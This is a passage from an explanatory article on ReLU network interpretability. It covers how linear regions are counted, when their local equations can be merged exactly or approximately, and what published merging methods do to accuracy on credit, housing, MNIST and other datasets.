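| Circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston housing | 13 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The number of examples per region falls from 25 for the wave to about three for the circles and the Boston data, and to barely more than one for the credit data. The wave and credit networks have the same number of hidden neurons, so the difference between them comes from the data and the number of inputs. Each extra input lets the neurons' boundaries separate examples along another direction.

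The credit count is close to the highest possible, since there can't be more occupied regions than examples. A larger dataset would probably have revealed more regions in the same network, so the count of 7,423 depends on the sample as much as on the network. There are only about 475 more applicants than occupied regions, so at most about 475 of these regions can contain two or more applicants, and at least 94% contain exactly one. Only about 130 regions contain both applicants who defaulted and applicants who didn't.

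### Why one example is weak support for an equation

An equation whose region contains a single training example still describes the network exactly there. But it can mislead a reader who takes its coefficients as facts about the data, for instance by concluding that a longer credit history lowers the risk of default for applicants like the one in that region.

A single example can test the equation's output at one point but not its coefficients. In Knauth's toy network, the equation x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 gives 8 at the input (2, 1). So do 4x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives x₁ the larger weight instead of x₂, and −3x₁ + 14, which makes the coefficient of x₁ negative. If (2, 1) were the only example in the region, all three equations would fit its label equally well. The network's coefficients there are an extrapolation, because they depend on weights that training fitted to examples in other regions.

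Regions with a few examples have much the same problem. A local equation for the Boston data has 13 coefficients and a constant, so determining it takes at least 14 examples. Only three of the 155 occupied regions have that many. In a region with a single class, the AUC is undefined because there are no pairs of positive and negative examples to rank. A constant score would classify the examples in such a region just as well as the local equation.

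Sudjianto and colleagues attribute these regions to networks with more parameters than the problem needs, and consider the regions' equations unreliable. They recommend either leaving the small regions out of the interpretation or merging them into larger neighbours. For the credit data, leaving them out would exclude most applicants.

### Many regions have nearly the same equation

Counting pieces gives every piece equal weight, even if its equation barely differs from its neighbor's. A curve with 100 kinks that each raise the slope by 0.001 has 101 linear pieces but is almost straight. The tent has only three kinks, but its slope changes by 1, 2 and 1 at them.

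Gamba and colleagues, in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), tested how much this matters in trained networks. They located the regions along lines through the input space and compared two measures. One was the density of regions, which earlier studies had used to judge how nonlinear a network is. The other accounted for each region's size and equation, including the constant. The two measures can disagree. Plate and colleagues summarize the finding as local redundancy, meaning that many regions have similar equations, so counting regions overstates how nonlinear the network is.

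As networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Gamba and colleagues found that effective nonlinearity decreases during the second fall, even though larger networks can represent more complicated functions.

Approximate merging relies on this kind of similarity, which varies across the tabular datasets. Sudjianto and colleagues plotted the direction of each equation's coefficients. In the Boston network, several of the larger regions had equations pointing in similar directions. In the circles network, the directions were spread all the way round, which is necessary for straight segments to trace a circle. But the Boston plot reduces 13 coefficients to two dimensions, so equations that look similar in it may still differ in the other dimensions.

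## When can pieces be merged without changing the function?

Two regions can share one entry in the list if their local equations are identical. For neighbouring regions, this requires that the neuron that switches at their border has no effect on the output. That is almost never the case, so exact merging usually shortens the list very little. The main exception is regions where a whole layer is off and the output is constant.

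### Same outputs, same probabilities or same class

Whether two regions count as equivalent depends on what the merged list has to reproduce. The strictest requirement is to reproduce the network's output, which means both regions must have the same coefficients and the same constant. This requirement applies to a network that predicts a number, such as a house price, if its predictions must stay the same.

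A classifier with several classes has one output, or score, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each result and the total by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose a network with one input x has class scores 2x, x and 0 when a certain neuron is off, and the neuron adds 3x + 1 to all three when it is on. At x = 1 the neuron is on, so the scores are 6, 5 and 4 instead of 2, 1 and 0, but both sets of scores give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The equations for the scores change at x = −1/3, where the neuron switches on, but either set of equations gives the right probabilities on both sides of that point.

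Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, explain models that users can reach only through an online service that returns probabilities. Their explanation for a class is the average difference between its weights and those of each other class. In the example, the first class's weight exceeds the other two by 1 and 2 on both sides of the border, so the average is 1.5 in both regions. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell the two regions apart. Merging them does lose the original scores, however. (In a yes/no network with a single output, the S-shaped curve gives every output a different probability, so equal probabilities require equal outputs.)

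The loosest requirement for merging is that the pieces predict the same class. BoundEx, the companion algorithm to SkelEx, cuts each polygon where the predicted class changes, then joins neighbouring parts with the same predicted class. An input can then be classified by finding the polygon that contains it. Pukowski and Lu point out that many facets of their networks' surfaces do not affect the class boundary, so this kind of merging can remove many of them.

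It also removes most of what the local equations explain. In Knauth's toy network, the inputs (2, 1) and (1.2, 1) lie in neighbouring regions with the equations x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 and 17x₁ + 4x₂ − 18. The outputs are 8 and 6.4, which both mean class 1, so a map of predicted classes groups the two inputs together. That map doesn't show that x₁ has 17 times as much effect on the output at the second input as at the first.

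Exact merging, in the rest of this section, means keeping the same outputs.

### What changes at a border

Neighbouring regions share a border with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line segment when there are two inputs. Huang proves that the activation patterns on the two sides differ in a single neuron, unless several neurons switch at the same border. On the side where this neuron is on, it passes its z to the later layers. These layers are linear within the region, so the output changes by a fixed multiple of z:

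equation on the "on" side = equation on the "off" side + λz

Here z is the neuron's own linear function of the inputs, and λ is its downstream effect, the change in the final output per unit of the neuron's output. Each route from the neuron to the final output that runs only through neurons that are on contributes the product of its weights, and λ is the sum of these products.

For example, take the toy network's region around (2, 1). Crossing its left side, x₁ = 1.25, turns on neuron 5, which has z = −4x₁ + 5 and an output weight of −4. This adds 16x₁ − 20 to the equation and gives 17x₁ + 4x₂ − 18, as before. Crossing the upper side turns on neuron 2, which has z = −x₁ + x₂ − 1. Neuron 2 feeds neuron 4 with weight 1 and neuron 5 with weight 7, but neuron 5 is off here. The only open route is through neuron 4, so λ = 1 · 1 = 1. The new equation is 5x₂ + 1, so x₁ has no effect in this region.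 If neuron 5 were on, the route through it would contribute 7 · (−4) = −28, and λ would be −27.

The slope therefore changes by λ times the neuron's slope. The neuron's slope can't be zero, because then z would be constant and there would be no border. So the two equations are identical exactly when λ is zero. For neighbouring pieces, comparing slopes is enough, because two linear functions that agree along a border and have the same slope also have the same constant.

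If several neurons switch at the same border, their changes add up, and the equations are identical if the sum is zero. Stargalla and colleagues give the exact condition for a network with one hidden layer. Neurons share a border when the weights and bias of each are a multiple, c, of those of one reference neuron. Let a be a neuron's output weight. The crease along the border disappears if

sum of a·c over neurons with positive c = sum of a·c over neurons with negative c.

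When the input crosses to the side where the reference neuron is on, neurons with positive c turn on and add their contribution to the slope, while those with negative c turn off and remove theirs.

### An example with one exact merge

Consider this function on the interval from −1 to 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 2)

It is a network with one hidden layer of four neurons. With the neurons in the order of the formula, its regions are:

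| Range of x | Activation pattern | Local equation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x |
| 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1x + 0.8 |

(At x = 0 itself all four neurons are off, but that pattern occurs only at this one point.)

Two neurons switch at 0. Taking the first as the reference, we get c = 1 and a = 1 for the first and c = −1 and a = −1 for the second. Both products are 1, so the condition holds and the kink disappears. The first neuron turns on and adds a slope of 1 just as the second turns off and removes a slope of 1. We can therefore merge the first two rows into one, "x, from −1 to 1", without changing f. The slope changes by −1 at 1 and by 0.1 at 2, so the four activation regions form three linear pieces. Approximate merging could also join the last two rows, but that would change f.

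Even the exact merge depends on the weights having these exact values. Changing the second neuron's bias from 0 to 0.01 moves its switching point to 0.01, so both neurons are on between 0 and 0.01. The equation is then x − 0.01 to the left of this gap, 2x − 0.01 inside it and x to the right. The outer two have the same slope but different constants, so no two of the three equations are identical. Regions that don't share a border therefore need to be compared by constant as well as slope.

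The pair ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so it can carry a number unchanged through a ReLU layer. Stargalla and colleagues use it this way in networks they construct for their proofs. For such a pair to appear in a trained network, training would have to produce two neurons with exactly matching borders and cancelling weights.

### Why exact merges are rare

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, if the weights are random, two activation regions have probability zero of sharing the same slope, provided each region has at least one neuron on in every layer. The regions need not be neighbours. A region's slope is the sum of the weight products along all open routes from the inputs to the output, where a route is open if every neuron on it is on. Different neurons are on in the two regions, so at least one route is open in one region and closed in the other. Setting the two slopes equal therefore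 gives a polynomial equation in the weights. Only a negligible set of weights satisfies this equation, just as a random point in a plane almost never lies exactly on a given curve. A network has only finitely many of these equations, so almost every choice of weights satisfies none of them.

In the toy network, the regions on either side of neuron 2's border can be merged only if the neuron's downstream effects cancel exactly. With neurons 4 and 5 both on, the total effect is 1 · 1 + 7 · (−4) = −27. If the weight of 7 were 0.25, the total would be zero and the regions could be merged. At 0.2501, it would be −0.0004, and merging them would change the function.

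Pieces are barely easier to merge if only the class probabilities must stay the same. The switching neuron's downstream effects on the class logits must then all be equal instead of all zero, which is also a coincidence for ordinary weights.

Trained weights aren't random draws, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out exact merges in a particular trained network. Exact merges become more likely after pruning, which makes a network smaller by setting weak weights to zero. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but then it is simpler to remove the neuron than to merge pieces.

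The rule is also used in theoretical work. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes a construction that keeps enough neurons on in earlier layers so that different activation regions have different equations.

Most borders therefore mark a change of slope, though the change can be small. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference in slope between neighbouring regions in place of the second derivative, which is zero inside every region. It argues that the largest differences occur at the borders of neurons in the narrowest layer.

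### The exception: a whole layer is off

Hanin and Rolnick's argument holds only where a path of active neurons runs through every layer. If every neuron in a later layer is off, earlier neurons don't affect the output. The output is the same constant wherever that layer is off, so all the borders that earlier neurons make there can be erased. Rolnick and Körding give this as an example where not every activation region is its own linear piece, as they otherwise assume.

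Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, measured how often regions merge in small random networks. Each network had seven inputs and ten neurons, in one of seven arrangements ranging from two layers, with eight and two neurons, to five layers of two. Wang generated 5,000 networks for each arrangement, drawing all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted the activation regions and linear pieces. The two counts were closer when the layers had similar widths. Wang links the difference to regions with constant output.

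These results fit a simple estimate of how often a whole layer is off. With weights and biases drawn symmetrically around zero, each neuron has a 50% chance of being off at any given input. A layer of two neurons is therefore entirely off in about a quarter of cases, which erases the borders of all eight first-layer neurons in the network with eight neurons followed by two. With two layers of five, the second layer is entirely off only one time in 32. With five layers of two, the chance that at least one layer is off is about 76%. Wang found that many of the deepest networks had a constant output everywhere.

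For a layer of 40 neurons, like those in the credit network, the same chance is about one in a trillion. Training changes the weights and could raise this chance. But the list of 7,423 equations would get much shorter only if constant regions covered a large share of the applicants, and the network would ignore all 35 features for those applicants.

### Merging while the regions are being computed

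Exact merging can still save work during unwrapping. When SkelEx applies ReLU to a neuron's polygon map, neighbouring polygons where the neuron's value is negative become flat at zero, so SkelEx can join them. In the small tent example, this reduces six stretches to four.

Merging saves work in the next step, where SkelEx overlays the maps of all neurons in the layer by checking every polygon in one map against every polygon in another. Two maps with 20 polygons each require 400 checks, but only 100 if merging halves the number of polygons in each. The overlaps become the polygons of the next layer, so removing a polygon early also reduces the work in later layers.

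Merging usually doesn't shorten the final list, though. In Pukowski and Lu's networks, which all had two inputs, the output usually had as many linear pieces as activation regions. They suggest that a border erased from one neuron's map tends to survive in another's. The output adds up the maps of the last hidden layer, so a border disappears from the output only if it's missing from all of them. They say that working with activation regions throughout would give the same result but take more computation.

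Wang's algorithm keeps all the activation regions until the output layer and only then groups connected regions with the same equation. This gives it more regions to process, but each one stays convex and is therefore easier to handle.

### Merged regions can be harder to describe

In the four-neuron example, merging shortened both the list and the description, because "from −1 to 0" and "from 0 to 1" became "from −1 to 1". With two or more inputs, the merged region may not be convex, and then the description doesn't shrink in the same way.

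The function max(−y, min(0, −x)) from the first section has such a merged region, where it equals −y. The region contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint, (0, 1), where the function is 0 and −y is −1. A point is in the region if y ≤ 0 or y ≤ x, and because of that "or", describing where this one equation applies takes at least two lists of inequalities.

With many features, these lists make up most of the description's length. In the credit network, each equation and each inequality has 36 numbers. Gaines and Bi's result limits the average number of sides per region to 70, and a region with 70 sides takes 2,520 numbers to describe. Merging two such regions saves one equation, but if their union isn't convex, most of the roughly 5,000 numbers in the two lists may have to stay.

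A function with few different equations can also have complicated shapes. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof that a function with R different equations never needs more than R! convex parts, where R! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to R. This limit is 120 for five equations and about 3.6 million for ten, though actual networks may need far fewer parts.

Some non-convex regions are easy to describe. Suppose a network with two inputs outputs zero everywhere except on a six-sided hill. Dividing the flat region around the hill into convex parts takes several lists of inequalities, but describing it as "everywhere outside the hill" takes only the hill's six inequalities. A computer can look up the equation for an input from its activation pattern without describing the region, and several patterns can share an equation. This gives the right equation for each input but doesn't show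 where that equation applies.

### Equal equations in separate places

Regions can also have the same equation without being neighbours, like the flat parts on either side of the small tent. Another example from Stargalla and colleagues has two inputs and three neurons in one hidden layer:

max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y)

Three lines through the origin divide the plane into six activation regions. The output is zero in the upper-left quarter, where all three neurons are off, and in the lower-right quarter, where all three are on and their contributions cancel. The other four regions have the equations x, y, −x and −y. Because the two zero regions share an equation, a list of equations needs only five entries.

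The two zero regions touch only at the origin, so it is unclear whether they count as one piece. Wang's algorithm joins regions with the same equation if they touch at all. Stargalla and colleagues show that this doesn't always produce the linear regions that Wang defines. They recommend joining regions only if they share a full border, such as a line segment in the plane. They note that linear programs can check this efficiently.

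Using one equation for separate regions doesn't change the function, as long as the list records every region where the equation applies. But the equation may not hold between those regions. In this example the output is 0 at (−1, 2) and (2, −1), but 0.5 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Similarly, a credit model could give income the same coefficient for two separate groups of applicants. A small rise in income would then have the same effect within both groups, but a bank couldn't use that coefficient to predict how the score would change for an applicant who moved from one group to the other.

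## How are similar pieces merged, and what does it do to accuracy?

Approximate merging gives one equation to several regions whose equations are similar but not identical, which changes the function. In the main method for tabular data, Sudjianto and colleagues group similar equations and fit a new one to the labelled data in each group. On four small datasets, this left between about two and ten equations on average. Accuracy fell clearly on two datasets with curved patterns, stayed about the same on house prices, and rose slightly on credit data, where a single logistic regression was often enough.

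### The merging algorithm

Sudjianto and colleagues start from the list of occupied regions and go through five steps:

1. Find each region's centre, which is the average of the training examples in the region.
2. Link each region to the T regions whose centres are nearest. T starts at a small share of the number of regions, such as 1%, and increases until the links connect all the regions.
3. Treat every equation as a group of its own, then repeatedly join the two most similar groups that have a link between them, until K groups remain. The measure of similarity is the Euclidean distance: take the difference in each coefficient and in the constant, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
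4. Move every group with no more than about 30 training examples into the nearest larger group.
5. Fit a new equation to the labelled examples in each group.

They choose K by trying the values 1 to 10, 15 and 20. For the credit network, which has 7,423 occupied regions, T starts at about 74. The links stop the algorithm from joining regions in distant parts of the input space just because their equations are similar. But the links depend only on the distance between centres, so two linked regions may not share a border.

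The fourth step has a large effect when regions are small. In the Boston network, the largest region contains 20 examples, so every region has to be merged with others.

The new equation comes from linear regression if the target is numerical and from logistic regression if it is yes/no. Logistic regression passes a linear equation through the S-shaped curve to get a probability. With many features, Sudjianto and colleagues regularize both by adding a penalty for large coefficients, which keeps the coefficients stable when features are correlated.

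After merging, the original network is still needed to assign each input to a group. It computes the input's activation pattern, and a lookup table gives the group for that pattern. If the pattern isn't in the table, the algorithm treats the input as the centre of a new region and finds the nearest regions in the table. For a new applicant whose pattern isn't in the credit network's table, the group would then depend on which training examples the applicant resembles, rather than directly on the activation pattern.

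### Merging two pieces of the four-region example

After exact merging, the function f from the previous section has three equations: x from −1 to 1, the constant 1 from 1 to 2, and 0.1x + 0.8 from 2 to 3. The slopes of the last two differ by only 0.1. The straight line that stays closest to both is 0.925 + 0.05x:

| x | Original | Merged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.975 | −0.025 |
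| 2 | 1 | 1.025 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.075 | −0.025 |

The difference is smaller between these points, so the error is at most 0.025. No other line has a smaller maximum error, because reducing the error at one of the three points increases it at another. Averaging the two equations gives 0.9 + 0.05x, which has the same slope but an error of up to 0.05.

The merged function jumps down by 0.025 at x = 1, where the first piece ends at a height of 1 and the merged line starts at 0.975. A ReLU network can't have such jumps. In a merged credit model, a jump can give two almost identical applicants noticeably different scores.

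Merging the first two equations would do much more damage. For neighbouring stretches of lengths a and b whose slopes differ by d, the smallest possible error of a single line is

d · a · b / (2(a + b)).

For the last two pieces this is 0.1 · 1 · 1 / 4 = 0.025. For the pieces "x" and "1", which have lengths 2 and 1 and slopes that differ by 1, it is 1 · 2 · 1 / 6 ≈ 0.33.

Refitting can give a different line, because it uses the labels instead of the network's equations. If the labels equal f exactly and the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3, linear regression gives 0.925 + 0.05x again. But suppose the true relationship is flat in this range, and the network bends upwards after 2 only because of a few unusual training examples. Refitting to all the examples between 1 and 3 then gives a line close to the constant 1. At x = 3 this line differs from the network by almost 0.1, about four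 times as much as before, but it is closer to the true relationship, so refitting has reduced fidelity and improved accuracy.

### A limit on the error

The change in output can be bounded for any number of features. Suppose a region has the local equation w·x + b, where w·x means multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding up the results. Merging replaces it with w′·x + b′. If c is any fixed point in the region, such as its centre, the difference between the two equations at x is

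(w − w′)·(x − c) + g,

where g is the difference at c itself. The first term can't be larger than the length of w − w′ times the distance from c to x. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) So, throughout the region,

error ≤ ‖w − w′‖ · r + |g|,

where r is the distance from c to the farthest input in the region. In the example, take the stretch from 2 to 3 and its centre, 2.5. Both equations give 1.05 there, so g is zero. The slopes differ by 0.05 and r is 0.5, so the limit is 0.025, which is exactly the largest error in the table.

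The same change in coefficients can therefore change the output more in a large region than in a small one. For an endless region, the bound on the output change is infinite unless the inputs are restricted to a range, such as the range of the data. For a yes/no problem, the predicted probability changes by at most a quarter of the bound, because the sigmoid function's slope is never above ¼.

Neighbouring regions have an advantage for merging because their equations agree on the shared border. Applying one region's equation in the other gives an error that starts at zero and grows with distance from the border. For example, if f kept the constant value 1 beyond x = 2, the error would rise from 0 at x = 2 to 0.1 at x = 3.

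The algorithm of Sudjianto and colleagues doesn't control this error directly. It groups equations by their coefficients and constants, regardless of how large their regions are, and refitting can then produce an equation unlike any of the originals.

### The distance depends on units and on the zero point

The distance between two lists of coefficients also depends on how the features are measured. Take three equations for a credit score:

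| Equation | Score per dollar of income | Score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.00002 | 0.04 |

The distance from A to B is 0.00004 and the distance from A to C is 0.01, so the algorithm would merge A with B. If income is in thousands of dollars, the income coefficients become 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, and the distance from A to B becomes 0.04. The distance from A to C is still 0.01, so the algorithm would merge A with C instead.

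The second choice is much better. A and B differ by 4 points in how much a $100,000 income gap between two applicants changes the score, while A and C differ by only half a point for a 50-year age gap. Many people rescale every feature to the same spread before training a network, which makes the choice of unit irrelevant.

The constant causes a separate problem, because it is the equation's value where all features are zero, which may be far from any data. Moving the zero point to c changes the constant from b to b + w·c, so the constants of equations with different coefficients can change by different amounts.

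In the four-region example, the equations 1 and 0.1x + 0.8 differ by 0.1 in slope and 0.2 in constant, so the distance between them is about 0.22. If x is the number of years since 2000, switching to calendar years turns the second equation into 0.1 · year − 199.2 and leaves the first at 1. The distance rises to about 200, even though the function is the same. If zero were at the border between the two pieces, the distance would be only 0.1.

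An alternative is to average the difference between two equations' outputs on the examples in their regions. This measure doesn't depend on the units or the zero point, and it is more closely related to fidelity.

### Results on four datasets

Sudjianto and colleagues ran the whole procedure 100 times on each dataset and measured accuracy on test data. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error, and standard deviations are in brackets:

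| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Merged | Equations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | error | 0.0486 (0.0356) | 0.0721 (0.0540) | 10.3 (2.4) |
| Circles | AUC | 0.9174 (0.0157) | 0.8720 (0.0288) | 9.4 (3.0) |
| Boston housing | error | 0.0074 (0.0027) | 0.0079 (0.0021) | 4.0 (1.3) |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.8002 (0.0091) | 0.8050 (0.0088) | 1.6 (1.1) |

Merging raised the average error on the wave by almost half. On the circles, the average AUC fell by nearly three times the standard deviation of the original networks' AUC. Sudjianto and colleagues nonetheless describe performance as still close to the original on all the datasets except the credit data, where it improved.

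The standard deviations measure how much single runs vary. If the runs are independent, an average over 100 of them is about ten times as precise as a single run. In that case, chance probably doesn't explain the results on the wave, the circles and the credit data, but it could explain the small increase in error on the Boston data. The runs on the real datasets aren't fully independent, however, because they reuse the same data.

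On the credit data, the 100 runs averaged about 1.6 equations, so at least 45 of them ended with only one. In those runs, merging amounts to replacing the network with one logistic regression fitted to all the applicants. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is too complicated for this dataset. A home-lending case in the same study showed a similar gain, from 0.8316 to 0.8388.

### Why merging helps on some data and hurts on others

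Merging reduces the errors a model makes by following noise in the training data, but increases the errors it makes by being too simple for the pattern. The credit network has almost one equation per applicant, so each equation can adapt to individual cases. A single logistic regression estimates 36 numbers from about 7,900 applicants, which averages out most of the noise. If the true pattern is nearly linear, the regression misses little of it.

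The results for individual networks fit this explanation. Sudjianto and colleagues also report training and test accuracy for one network per dataset:

| Dataset | Measure | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | error | 0.0113 | 0.0117 |
| Circles | AUC | 0.9215 | 0.9320 |
| Boston housing | error | 0.0022 | 0.0094 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.8325 | 0.7980 |

The Boston and credit networks did clearly worse on new data than on the training data, which is a sign of overfitting, so a simpler model could be more accurate. The other two networks did about as well on both, so merging could only remove useful detail.

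Some of the accuracy gain on the credit data may also come from regularization, because the refitted equations for the Boston and credit data had a penalty on large coefficients. Training the original network with a similar penalty would be one way to check.

Curvature doesn't fully explain the losses on the other two datasets, either. The software that generated the circles puts them at radii of 1 and 0.8 by default, and the noise was 0.1. Ranking points only by their distance from the centre would give an AUC of about 0.92, so the original networks were already close to the best possible result. A regular nine-sided polygon can follow a circle midway between the two to within about 0.03, much less than the noise, so nine well-chosen equations should lose very little accuracy.

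In one run, the two largest merged groups had sensible edges. The first group's equation, 5.32 + 4.36x₁ + 4.11x₂, equals zero along a line 0.89 from the centre, between the two circles. Average accuracy probably fell to 0.8720 because of groups with worse edges, such as those that stretch too far around the circle for a single edge to work.

The wave is similar. It rises or falls in nine stretches, and a rough calculation suggests that one well-placed line for each would leave an error of about 0.02, half of it from noise. The merged models used about ten lines and had an average error of 0.0721. Part of this error comes from the original networks, whose average error of 0.0486 is about four times that of the single network in the second table, so in many runs the network hadn't learned the wave well before merging.

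### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison doesn't include linear or logistic regression fitted directly to all the data. The only simple model is a small network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, used as a baseline for the flattened networks. For the credit data, direct logistic regression is the obvious alternative, since merging often produces a logistic regression. If it reaches the same AUC, training and unwrapping a network doesn't improve the final predictions.

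For the other datasets, a useful test would be to group the training examples by their features alone, without a network, and fit one regression to each group. If this were as accurate as the merged model, the network's regions wouldn't be improving accuracy. Four regressions might do well on the Boston data simply because they are more flexible than one.

Sudjianto and colleagues also report no measure of the merged models' fidelity to the original network, only how well the new equations predict the labels. A bank that wants to explain decisions its network has already made would need to know how often the merged model disagrees with the network.

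The merged pieces' outputs are easy to compare with the original network's, because that network is still available. Plate and colleagues report a looser check for a different method, which reduces the number of regions by changing the network itself. They used ReLU networks to stand in for three chemical processes in an optimization problem, and the reduced networks led to solutions within 1% of the reference. That figure describes the optimization results, not how closely the networks' outputs agree.

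An advantage of refitting is that standard regression software can calculate a confidence interval for each coefficient. In the largest merged group for the circles, the coefficient of x₁ is 4.36, with a 95% interval from 2.80 to 5.92. Sudjianto and colleagues call this an "exact and consistent" form of interpretability, but the refitted equations aren't exact in the sense used earlier, because they no longer reproduce the network's output. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the groups were fixed in advance, but the groups come from a network trained on the same labels.

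### Averaging equations in digit classifiers

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, merge equations without refitting. They trained networks on the MNIST digit images and computed the local equations for all 60,000 training images. Even in simple networks, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another, so exact merging would barely have reduced the number of equations.

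For each of the ten digit outputs separately, Sattelberg and colleagues used k-means, a method that sorts points into k groups around their averages. Here each point is an equation's list of coefficients and its constant. To classify a test image, they took these steps:

1. Run the original network on the image and compute the ten local equations.
2. Replace each equation with the nearest of the k group averages for that output.
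3. Apply the ten averaged equations to the image and choose the digit with the highest output.

The method does not link nearby regions, so two images can share an averaged equation even if they look nothing alike. The choice of units matters less here than it does for features such as income and age, because all the features are pixels.

The first version of the study covered four networks, and the journal version, *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (2023), added a fifth. "Dense" is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The two small convolutional networks have the same design but different starting weights, and Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 are much larger image networks. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each classified correctly:

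| Equations per output | Dense | Small conv. 1 | Small conv. 2 | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 63.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 89.8 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 93.8 |

With one averaged equation per output, the classifier is linear. This works fairly well for the dense network, but for Inception it is no better than guessing among ten digits. With ten equations per output, Inception reaches 96.6%, higher than the original dense network, but ResNet only 81.7%. Inception and ResNet are almost equally accurate before merging, so the original accuracy alone doesn't show how much merging a network can tolerate.

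Sattelberg and colleagues take the results as evidence that the number of regions is an imperfect guide to a network's complexity. Merging still lowered accuracy in every case. Inception misclassified 92 test images before merging and 340 with ten equations per output. Even with 10,000 equations, one for every six training images, it misclassified 248.

The label "10 equations" also understates how much of the network is left, because there are ten for each output, or 100 in total. Each output chooses its equation separately, so up to 10 billion combinations are possible, though far fewer will occur in practice. Choosing the equations also requires the original network, which supplies the image's own local equations, so a high score doesn't mean that 100 equations could classify digits by themselves. Sattelberg and colleagues present the method as a tool for analysis, and say they don't yet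 have a way to turn the groups into a smaller network.

The study reports accuracy but not fidelity, meaning how often the merged equations agree with the network. Fidelity would be the natural thing to measure, because the averages come straight from the network. The study also gives no figure for a linear classifier trained directly on the images. Logistic regression usually gets about 92% of MNIST test images right. The dense network's single averaged equation gets only 86.8%, although the 2020 version describes it as very close to the best linear classifier. The dense network needs about ten equations per output to match logistic regression. Sattelberg and colleagues warn that MNIST is a nearly linear dataset, which may have made merging look easier than it is elsewhere.

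### Training a network to have fewer pieces

A change in training can reduce the number of regions before merging. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a network to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Its first part extracts 150 features from the text, and a ReLU layer with 30 neurons uses them to classify the review. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero.

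Without the penalty, the ReLU part had 621 local equations and the network classified 90.7% of the test reviews correctly. A small penalty reduced the equations to 25, and the larger penalty used in the final model reduced them to six, with an accuracy of 90.67%. Zhao and colleagues propose using the Aletheia merging algorithm on any redundant regions that remain.

Five of the six equations added nothing to accuracy. The equation of the largest region, applied to all 10,000 test reviews, was also right 90.67% of the time. Three of the other regions contained only one test review each. As with the credit data, the final classifier was essentially one linear equation, but here its inputs were features that the first part of the network had learned.

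Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, also reduce the number of regions during training, by adding a penalty on the neurons' outputs that encourages neurons to stay off. Their clustering only groups inputs with the same activation pattern, so each cluster is an occupied region and its equation reproduces the network exactly there. Their networks were very small, with hidden layers of four and two neurons.

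Their first test used 100,000 artificial examples with ten yes/no features. The label was "yes" if features 1 and 3 were both true, or if feature 2 was true and feature 3 false. The other seven features were noise. The network classified every example correctly and had three occupied regions:

- In the first, all neurons were off. It contained every example with the label "no".
- The second contained the examples where features 1 and 3 were true. Its equation gave feature 1 a positive coefficient and feature 2 a coefficient of zero.
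- The third contained the examples where feature 2 was true and feature 3 false, and the roles of features 1 and 2 were reversed.

The regions matched the parts of the rule that produced the labels. Without the penalty, the network was just as accurate but had eight regions, one for each combination of the first three features. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore need different numbers of equations. Picchiotti and Gori don't compare the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, which could express the same rule by splitting on feature 3 first and then on feature 1 or feature 2.

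In the second test, the same kind of network predicted which Titanic passengers survived, using seven features such as age, sex and ticket class. It was right for 77% of them and again had three regions. One contained a mixture of passengers, 38% of whom survived. Another contained only third-class men, 4% of the passengers, and the network predicted that they all died. The third contained only first-class women, 16% of the passengers, and the network predicted that they all survived. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival in the third region and lowered it in the other two.

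This test has no simple baseline either. In the training file of the Kaggle competition that supplied the data, 233 of 314 women survived and 468 of 577 men died, so predicting survival for every woman and death for every man is right for about 79% of those passengers. The network's accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer its three equations to a rule with one feature. Picchiotti and Gori also point out that larger networks could have a great many regions, and that a coefficient isn't a reliable measure of a feature's importance when features are strongly correlated, as ticket class and fare are.

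## Can the network itself be rebuilt with fewer pieces?

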